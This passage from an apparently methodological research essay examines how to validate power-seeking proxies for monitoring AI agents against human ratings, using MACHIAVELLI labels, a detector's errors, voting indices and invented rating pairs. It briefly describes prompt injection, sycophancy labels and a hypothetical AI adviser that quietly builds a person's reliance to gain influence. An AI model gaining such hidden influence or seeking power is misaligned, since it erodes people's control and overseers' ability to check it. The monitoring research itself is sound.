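The specific question helped most with power. A related test removed Llama's choice, leaving only the task of identifying which option the annotations flagged. In that test, specific questions raised AUROC by 0.095 for acquiring power or resources and by 0.027 for harm, but made no difference when the labels combined all 13 of the game's annotation categories.

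Asking about acquisition may work better than asking about wrongness in general, but the comparison changed both the wording and the format of the question. The best specific method asked about each option separately and subtracted the answers, whereas the general question asked for a choice between them. The general question also already included a short description of the behaviour. A test that isolates the wording would ask about each option separately both times, once about acquiring power and once about wrongdoing with no mention of power. Scoring the wrongdoing answers against the power labels would also show how well a proxy can do on these labels without measuring power.

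Guo and colleagues chose the best of 15 to 40 ways of asking on half of the items and tested it on the other half. Choosing and testing on the same items would have overstated AUROC by up to 0.13 on their smallest datasets. Anyone who picks a proxy's horizon or text encoder by its agreement with human ratings needs to split the data the same way.

#### What limits agreement with these labels

One limit is that the labels depend on what happens later in the game. In one item, the options are "I just find a quiet spot for a mid-afternoon nap" and a plan to get in somewhere by posing as a rich guest. The annotations flag the nap. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the deception was the worse option, and most people reading the same text would probably agree. Perhaps the nap restores the player's energy or leads to a profitable encounter, but readers can't tell that from either option. In another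 item, the annotations flag "I'm ready" rather than a question about how to sabotage the mission.

A reader of the scene could get such items right only by luck, so a perfect score isn't a realistic goal. The right benchmark is people's score on the same text. If they also reach an AUROC of about 0.83, Jev is doing as well as the information allows.

Showing a detector more information doesn't always help. In another of the study's datasets, the labels were supposed to identify sycophantic answers, which defer to the user's opinion, but they actually recorded whether the answers were wrong. Giving Jev the correct answers raised its AUROC on those labels from 0.540 to 0.941. After the researchers relabelled the items by whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, giving Jev the correct answers lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288. Showing a power proxy the next scene of a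 MACHIAVELLI game would probably raise its agreement with the labels too, but the proxy would no longer measure what the player could do before that scene.

The second limit that Guo and colleagues identify is position bias. Llama usually picked the second option, whether the flagged option came second (71% to 76% of the time) or first (74% to 84%). Its choices therefore had almost nothing to do with the flags, and a label of "power-seeking" mostly means that the flagged option came second. The useful label for validating a proxy is the option the annotations flag, not the one Llama picked. Presenting each pair in both orders would show whether the proxy or the raters are also affected by order.

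Some of the text is also faulty. Roughly a fifth of the power items contain a placeholder where the game should have inserted something like a character's name.

The study's other test of power-seeking is too small to support firm conclusions. It has 31 items, 9 of them positive, and the two language models that judged 30 of the items had a kappa of only 0.29.

Jev's repeated answers to the MACHIAVELLI items correlated at 0.997 or more, but consistent answers can still be wrong. On harmful requests, where human labels were available, its accuracy was 96% when all three annotators agreed and 71% when they were split. A study of power ratings should likewise report agreement separately for clear and disputed items. Performance also depends on the games used, since AUROC on the harm labels fell from 0.918 to 0.851 with a different set of games.

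These results concern a detector that reads text and answers questions. They suggest that a language model can reproduce much of what MACHIAVELLI's annotators recorded, but they don't test whether empowerment or POWER matches human judgment. The main papers on those measures don't test this either. Song and colleagues compared EELMA with counts and task rewards, while Turner and colleagues relied on proofs and constructed examples. Yiu and colleagues' star machines come closer to such a test, but the first study had only two levels of empowerment and nobody rated power. A direct test would have people rate the states of a small environment with known values, then fill in the multitrait-multimethod table.

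### Nations, voters and exchange networks

Political scientists and sociologists have compared formal measures of power with people's judgments, or with what people obtain. In 1970 Norman Alcock and Alan Newcombe compared perceptions of national power with statistics such as national income and military spending. Rating nations is like rating states in a maze in that raters must combine many kinds of ability into one judgment.

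But countries differ enormously in size, and that makes agreement easier to achieve. If a measure correlates with ratings at r across all cases, then in a subset where the measure's spread is only a fraction k of the original, the correlation falls to

kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

assuming the same straight-line relation and scatter. With r = 0.9 and k = 1/3, the result is 0.57. An AI study that includes both closed sessions and full administrator access is like one that includes both Luxembourg and the United States. A monitor often has to compare two administrator pages, so the study should also report agreement among states with similar scores.

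Voting-power indices are closer to empowerment and POWER, because they are calculated from rules. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the chance that its vote turns a coalition from losing to winning when members join one at a time in random order. In the Council of the European Economic Community in 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Many decisions required 12 of the 17 votes.

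| Member | Share of votes | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% |

Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome because every other member had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11. Someone who judged power by share of votes would still rank the six members exactly as the index does. The rank correlation would be perfect even though the rater credited Luxembourg with power it didn't have. Rank agreement therefore can't replace a direct check of how people rate states with zero power.

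Luxembourg's ministers could still persuade colleagues or trade favours across issues, and the index ignores this. In their study of decision-making in the later European Union, Robert Thomson and colleagues used experts' ratings of each actor's capabilities alongside voting-power indices. Experts who follow negotiations can take informal influence into account. Similarly, an AI agent might have narrow permissions but give advice that the site's administrators usually follow. A proxy computed from permissions would give this agent a low score and an expert might give it a high one, so the rating question needs to specify whether influence through other people counts. The analogy is limited because EU experts rate a few governments they have watched for years, while raters of AI agents see many unfamiliar situations for a minute or two each.

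Karen Cook and colleagues (1983) used outcomes instead of opinions. They studied exchange networks, in which people can trade only with certain partners and a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another. For example, five people in a line, A to E, might each be able to make one deal per round with a neighbour. C is in the middle and has the shortest average distance to the others, so common measures of network centrality rank C first. But A can deal only with B, and E only with D, so B and D can get good terms from them and don't need to offer C much.

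Cook and colleagues' experiment on a five-person network built around this pattern supported that reasoning. The people next to the ends gained the advantage, not the person in the centre. A measure that counted options as if every partner would accept a deal would miss this result, because B, C and D each have two partners. Heitzig and Potham's measure could in principle capture it, because it includes a model of how other people behave.

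This design also works well for groups of AI agents that trade resources or divide up work. The researcher can assign positions, let the agents bargain, and compare each position's proxy score with what the agents in it obtain. The same agents should take turns in every position so that differences in skill don't affect the result. The method is less suited to a single agent on a website, because the agent has no one to bargain with and may change the network itself, for instance by finding a password.

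## Telling a failed proxy from a mistaken rater

A low correlation between a proxy and human ratings doesn't show which is wrong. To find out, the analyst has to look at individual pairs of states that the proxy and the raters rank in opposite orders. In a small environment, the exact value gives a third ranking, and the dominance order sometimes gives a fourth. Comparing these rankings usually narrows the explanation to one or two candidates.

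### The decision procedure

The analyst should first check that the disagreement is real. The proxy's ordering should hold across training seeds, and the raters' majority should be too large to attribute easily to chance. If 20 raters have no preference within a pair, they still split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so 60 such pairs would produce two or three false majorities. A split of at least 16 to 4 happens by chance 1.2% of the time. The proxy, the exact value and the rating question must also concern the same quantity over the same horizon.

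1. If the exact value and the raters agree and the proxy doesn't, the proxy has an estimation failure.
2. If the proxy and the exact value agree against the raters, check whether one state dominates the other, meaning that it allows every future the other allows.
   - If the raters favour the dominated state, suspect that they made an error or misread the question, provided the formal model contains every option they can see.
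   - If neither state dominates and informed raters keep agreeing with each other, suspect a definition failure.
   - If neither state dominates and the raters stay split, treat the pair as having no single right answer.
3. If the proxy and the raters agree against the exact value, suspect that the formal model is incomplete or that the proxy and the raters share a bias.

Dominance matters in step 2 because the dominating state does at least as well for every goal, so a rater can't defend the reversed ranking by appealing to different goals. A rater who calls the two states equal hasn't made an error, because the dominating state may do no better for the goals that rater has in mind.

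When neither state dominates, raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. Oberman gives the example of one person who is wealthy but housebound and another who is poor but mobile. Ranking them requires a further judgment, such as which goals matter, and raters who make that judgment differently may never agree.

Dominance can count against raters only if they were asked what the agent could do. If they were asked how much difference the agent's choices will make given its habits, they can rightly give a lower rating to a state with more options. Effective empowerment can also be lower in a state with more options, so dominance can't show which is right when raters' judgments differ from EELMA's own target.

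On a real website there is no exact value, but the analyst can still build dominated pairs by copying a page in a sandbox and giving the agent an extra permission in one copy. The permission works like the discardable key in the maze. If raters say it adds power, but a proxy for POWER or empowerment scores the page lower with the permission than without it, the proxy has failed.

### Mistakes and real differences of opinion

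Step 2 requires the analyst to separate careless answers from considered ones. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with several sources of error. Applied to power ratings, their basic model is

rating = true value + error the state causes in everyone + the rater's standing tendency + noise of the moment

In one illustration, people check whether claims are true. An annotator without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong on both attempts, which is a standing tendency. The same annotator labels a claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly the next time, which is noise. If people rate the same states twice, the analyst can estimate both the standing tendency and the noise.

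Collecting more ratings doesn't correct an error that a state causes in every rater. If a page full of dead buttons makes everyone overestimate the agent's power, the ratings look the same as they would if the page really gave the agent more power, and adding raters only makes the wrong average more precise. To detect the error, the analyst needs something from outside the ratings, such as a dominated pair or a second version of the page without the buttons.

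Chew and colleagues also extend the model to tasks where each annotator can have their own correct answer, and offer a test of which version suits a dataset better. They tried it on data from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which had introduced a direct way to separate errors from legitimate variation.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators judge whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. The 500 items came from a collection where earlier annotators had disagreed. The four annotators gave a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it. A label counts as an error if no annotator who gave it still accepts their own reason.

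In one item, the text says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

Krippendorff's alpha for the original labels was 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels whose annotators had rejected their own reasons, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that most of the other annotators accepted. The 0.69 is less informative, because removing labels that other people reject is almost certain to raise agreement. The 0.50 may also partly reflect conformity, since the annotators saw each other's reasons before judging their own.

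The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when raters reviewed their own reasons. By this standard, about a third of the labels beyond one per item were mistakes. The paper also reports self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items, but under its own definition there can be at most 129 such items, because only 129 distinct labels disappear at this stage. 188 is probably the number of items where someone rejected any reason, even if another reason still supported the label.

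The same method would work for power ratings. Raters would choose the more powerful state in each pair, give a reason, and review all the reasons a month later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or about five minutes per item. At that rate, 60 pairs of states would take each rater about five hours.

Statistical models can estimate which raters are reliable without asking for their reasons. The best-known method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, starts from provisional answers such as the majority's. It estimates each rater's accuracy against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on accurate raters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. If the first prefers the orders page and the other two prefer the login page, the odds are (0.9/0.1)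 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, in favour of the orders page. This assumes that the raters err independently and that there was no prior reason to favour either page.

The method can go badly wrong on power ratings. If most raters only count buttons, it will score them as accurate and the careful minority as unreliable. It also assumes that every item has one right answer, so it would count one side of a legitimate disagreement as mistaken. It is safer to estimate raters' accuracy from dominated pairs, where the analyst has an independent reason to favour one answer.

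#### Equal agreement doesn't mean the same errors

If a proxy agrees with raters about as well as they agree with each other, the remaining disagreement may, but need not, come from ambiguous cases. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, provide a good test of this explanation. They studied what chatbots do when a user objects to an answer. A language model labelled whether the chatbot had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. The model's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, and the kappa between two human annotators was 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between labels.

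But where both people chose the same label, the language model matched them only 44.9% of the time, so many of its errors were on cases that people found clear. Agreement rises to 85.2% when "softened" and "maintained" are counted as one label and "replaced" and "dropped" as another, so most of these errors were about the degree of revision.

The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The language model matched the first annotator on 70.9% of 320 responses. The second annotator labelled 100 of these and agreed with the first on 69. If the language model matched them on 31 of those 69 (44.9%), it matched the first annotator on at most 62 of the 100 and on at least 75% of the other 220. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so either one of the figures is wrong or the 100 responses were unusual.

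Even so, two kappas can be similar when the two sets of errors fall on different items. Reporting clear and disputed pairs separately avoids this problem, because ambiguity can't explain frequent misses on the clear pairs.

### Follow-up tests

The most direct test of a misreading is to show raters the consequences and ask again. In a sandbox, each rater can press every button and see where it leads. Raters should not see the exact value or the proxy's score. Some people change their answer just because they are asked again, so the test should include control pairs that they ranked correctly the first time. If 12 of 16 raters switch on the disputed pair but only 2 of 20 switch on a control pair, a misreading probably explains most of the switching.

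To find out whether a split is lasting, the analyst shows raters the same pair again some weeks later. Suppose 20 raters split 10 to 10. About half will repeat their answers if they are guessing, and nearly all will if each has a settled view. If all 20 were guessing, 18 or more would repeat their answers in only about one in 5,000 studies.

Other tests change one feature of a state while keeping its exact power the same. To test the effect of noise, the analyst can compare an agent that has two certain outcomes with one that can aim for any of four and hits its target 81% of the time, with misses spread evenly over the other three. Both have one bit of empowerment. Raters who consistently choose the four-outcome state give variety more weight than empowerment does. Neither state dominates, so this preference would count against the definition, not the raters. It would fit POWER better, since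 POWER under uniform rewards is 0.72 for the four-outcome state and 0.67 for the other.

Novelty and moral tone are easier to vary because only the description has to change. A button that deletes a set of records can be labeled "clear test orders" or "erase customers' orders" while the transition table stays the same. Each rater should see only one version, because a rater who sees both will notice what the test is about. If the harsher wording raises the ratings, people are partly rating harm. The analyst should also run the proxy on both versions. The exact value is the same for both, so if the proxy's scores differ by more than they usually do between seeds, the difference is an estimation error.

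These tests also help show whether errors are random, which matters because recruiting more raters helps only with random errors. Suppose raters reverse 10 of 40 dominated pairs, and in 20 of the 40 the weaker state has the more harmful description. If harm didn't affect the ratings, about five of the ten reversals would fall in those 20 pairs, and nine or more would fall there only about 0.4% of the time.

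A systematic error can also be a sign of faulty labels. Guo and colleagues found such a fault in a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an AI system is processing. Jev's general question had an AUROC of 0.231 on the benchmark's labels, far enough below 0.5 to show that it tended to give higher scores to responses labelled negative than to those labelled positive. The benchmark labelled a response positive only if the model had followed the hidden instruction and answered it correctly. Of the 89 responses labelled negative, 83 had followed the instruction but given a wrong answer. With corrected labels, the same scores separated positives from negatives almost perfectly, though only seven negatives were left.

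### Six invented pairs

The pairs of states below and their ratings and proxy scores are invented, but the exact values are correct for the states described. The target is one-step empowerment, and 20 raters say which state in each pair lets the agent reliably bring about more different outcomes. In every pair except the one from the toy website, the agent has to press a working button, and pressing a dead one doesn't count as a move. Each working button leads to a different outcome, with certainty unless the table gives a probability.

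| First state / second state | Proxy (bits) | Exact (bits) | Raters choosing first | Dominating state | Follow-up | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders page / login page of the toy website | 1.1 / 1.5 | 2.00 / 1.43 | 19 | First | New seeds give the same order | Estimation failure |
| Three working and six dead buttons / the same three working buttons and one more | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.58 / 2.00 | 16 | Second | After trying the buttons, 2 choose the first | Misreading |
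| Three buttons and a help chat / the same three buttons and one more | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.58 / 2.00 | 17 | Second, without the chat | 15 say the agent could ask for access | Incomplete model |
| Two sure outcomes / four outcomes, each hit 75% of the time | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.00 / 0.79 | 3 | Neither | After trying both, 3 still choose the first | Definition failure |
| Set a price to one of five levels / give a colleague one of four roles | 2.3 / 2.0 | 2.32 / 2.00 | 11 | Neither | 18 repeat their answer a month later | No single right answer |
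| "Admin" page with two report buttons / "Notes" page with four editing buttons | 2.2 / 1.6 | 1.00 / 2.00 | 16 | Neither | With neutral names, the proxy and 17 of 20 new raters favour the second | Shared bias |

The help-chat pair shows why the proviso about visible options is needed. Its numbers look like those of the pair with the dead buttons, so an analyst who didn't ask for reasons would conclude that 17 people were wrong. But if staff would open either of two further pages on request, the first state has five outcomes, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In that case the raters were right, and both the exact value and the proxy were too low.

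In the pair with unreliable outcomes, the raters understood the odds and still preferred the state with more outcomes. One pair isn't enough to reject empowerment, because something specific to that example may have influenced the raters. The analyst should test other pairs that trade variety against reliability before concluding that people weigh the two differently than empowerment does.

The raters who split over prices and roles seem to disagree about whether control over goods or control over people matters more. The proxy shouldn't gain or lose credit for this pair. A study that keeps such pairs in its overall agreement score should at least report how many there are, since they limit how high the score can go.

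The proxy and the raters both favored the "Admin" page because both had learned that the word usually goes with extra rights. Their agreement was therefore not good evidence against the exact value, even though a neural network and a group of people have so little in common. The preference disappeared when the page was renamed. If it had survived, an incomplete model would have been the more likely explanation.

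### Classifying the published failures

None of the published failures comes with a proxy score, an exact value and a set of ratings for the same pair, so the diagnoses below are provisional.

| Published case | Likely diagnosis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negative EELMA scores for invalid passwords | Estimation failure | The exact average can't be negative |
| Counting on reworded grid text | Faulty reference values | Each new wording counts as a new state |
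| High scores for invalid tool calls in retail tasks | Estimation failure, if error messages aren't part of the state | The calls change the text but not the shop's data |
| High score, low reward when browsing outside the sandbox | No failure shown | Reward doesn't measure power |
| No relation with reward on the shop site | Can't be diagnosed | No exact values or ratings |
| One strong job offer against several poor ones | Possible definition failure | Empowerment ignores how good an option is |
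| Influence over other people's beliefs | Incomplete model, possibly also definition failure | The state leaves out what people believe |
| MACHIAVELLI's label for the nap | Neither reader nor detector at fault | The label depends on later events |

The negative scores are the clearest case of a failed proxy. An action's exact score measures how far the action shifts the probabilities of future states, and this can't be negative on average. Apart from sampling noise, EELMA's mean of −0.152 bits for invalid passwords is therefore at least 0.152 bits too low.

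Song and colleagues say in their results section that the off-site browsing artificially inflates empowerment, but in their discussion they call it genuine control that is irrelevant to the task. The second description fits their definition of empowerment better, because that definition doesn't refer to the task.

In the researchers' job-offer example, which is about salary negotiations, one strong offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Someone who can accept or decline a single strong offer has one bit of empowerment, while someone who can accept one of three poor offers or decline them all has two. Neither situation dominates the other, because the offers are different. POWER with independent uniform rewards also ranks the three poor offers higher, at 4/5 compared with 2/3, so switching to POWER helps only if the reward distribution makes the strong offer better for most goals.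 Nobody has collected ratings for this example, so for now the evidence that the definition fails is the researchers' own intuition.

Some raters may disagree with EELMA even when both are right, because they are measuring different things. When Song and colleagues increased the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to five, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the maximum the puzzle allowed. Raters who judged the available moves would therefore increasingly disagree with EELMA's scores, which estimate effective empowerment.

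#### Influence over beliefs

Song and colleagues say that empowerment misses indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions, although the formula doesn't exclude beliefs. If the state records what a shop manager believes and the agent's message changes that belief, the message carries information about the future state. But EELMA works from web pages, which don't show what the manager believes. Under the procedure, we would therefore suspect an incomplete model before a faulty definition.

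Oberman's model of an AI adviser shows how to fill the gap, and where a definition failure might remain. The state includes the person's reliance ε, the fraction of their behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after every message:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. If an adviser sends ten such messages, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, reliance rises from 0 to 0.60 but the person's behaviour doesn't change.

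Now suppose the person chooses between two actions and would take the first by default. With no reliance, the adviser's recommendation makes no difference, so its one-step empowerment over the person's action is zero. At a reliance of 0.60, the person takes the second action 60% of the time when the adviser recommends it, and the adviser's empowerment is about 0.41 bits. Adding reliance to the state is therefore enough for exact empowerment to reflect the adviser's growing influence.

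An adviser that always recommends the default action has zero effective empowerment over the person's choice, however much the person relies on it. If informed raters consistently say that such an adviser has gained power, the definition of effective empowerment is wrong, and no improvement to EELMA could fix it. This case may matter to a monitor because the adviser could start recommending something else at any time.

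### Does the procedure protect the theory?

An obvious objection to this approach is that human judgment can't test the theory if the analyst can dismiss every rating that contradicts it. When people disagree with the exact value, the analyst can call them mistaken, and if they persist, the analyst can say they misunderstood the question.

Deciding whether the proxy or the label is wrong leaves room for discretion. Guo and colleagues read 311 cases where the detector Jev disagreed with a benchmark's label. They blamed Jev for 25.4% and defects in the labels for about 43%. In another 24.1%, the label and a reasonable reading of the behaviour differed, and the rest were unclassified. Only one reader classified each case. The result also depended on which benchmarks they counted, as Jev's share rose to 35% without the two that supplied nearly half of the cases. The audit was useful for finding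 faulty labels, but its percentages don't reliably measure how often Jev was at fault.

The best reply to the objection is to set the rule for classifying disagreements before anyone sees the ratings. The analyst publishes the pairs, the options in each state, the dominance ranking, the exact question, the majority required and the follow-up tests. The analyst also states which results would count against the definition. Two people then classify the disagreements without knowing which ordering came from the proxy and which from the raters. The analyst can call raters wrong only on pairs where one state dominates the other. On other pairs, stable agreement among raters that contradicts the exact value counts against the definition.

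Weber-Genzel and colleagues' test also helps because it defines error without relying on any theory of power. A judgment is a mistake if the person who made it later rejects their own reason for it. If most of the raters who reversed dominated pairs also reject their reasons after a month, the analyst has independent support for calling them mistaken.

Fixing the rule early stops the analyst from adjusting it later, but the rule could still be wrong. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain power by giving up the ability to make concessions, because the other side then has to give way. Raters who prefer the negotiator with fewer options may be considering how the other side will react. A formal model that treats the other side's behaviour as fixed is incomplete because it omits this reaction. Once the model includes it, the two situations lead to different futures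 and the negotiator with more options no longer dominates.

People might also think that extra options reduce power when those options confuse whoever has to choose, and Heitzig and Potham's model of limited reasoning allows for this. The plan should therefore also specify what evidence would count against dominance. If most raters still prefer the dominated state after trying both, and stand by their reasons a month later, the analyst should stop treating that kind of pair as having a known answer.
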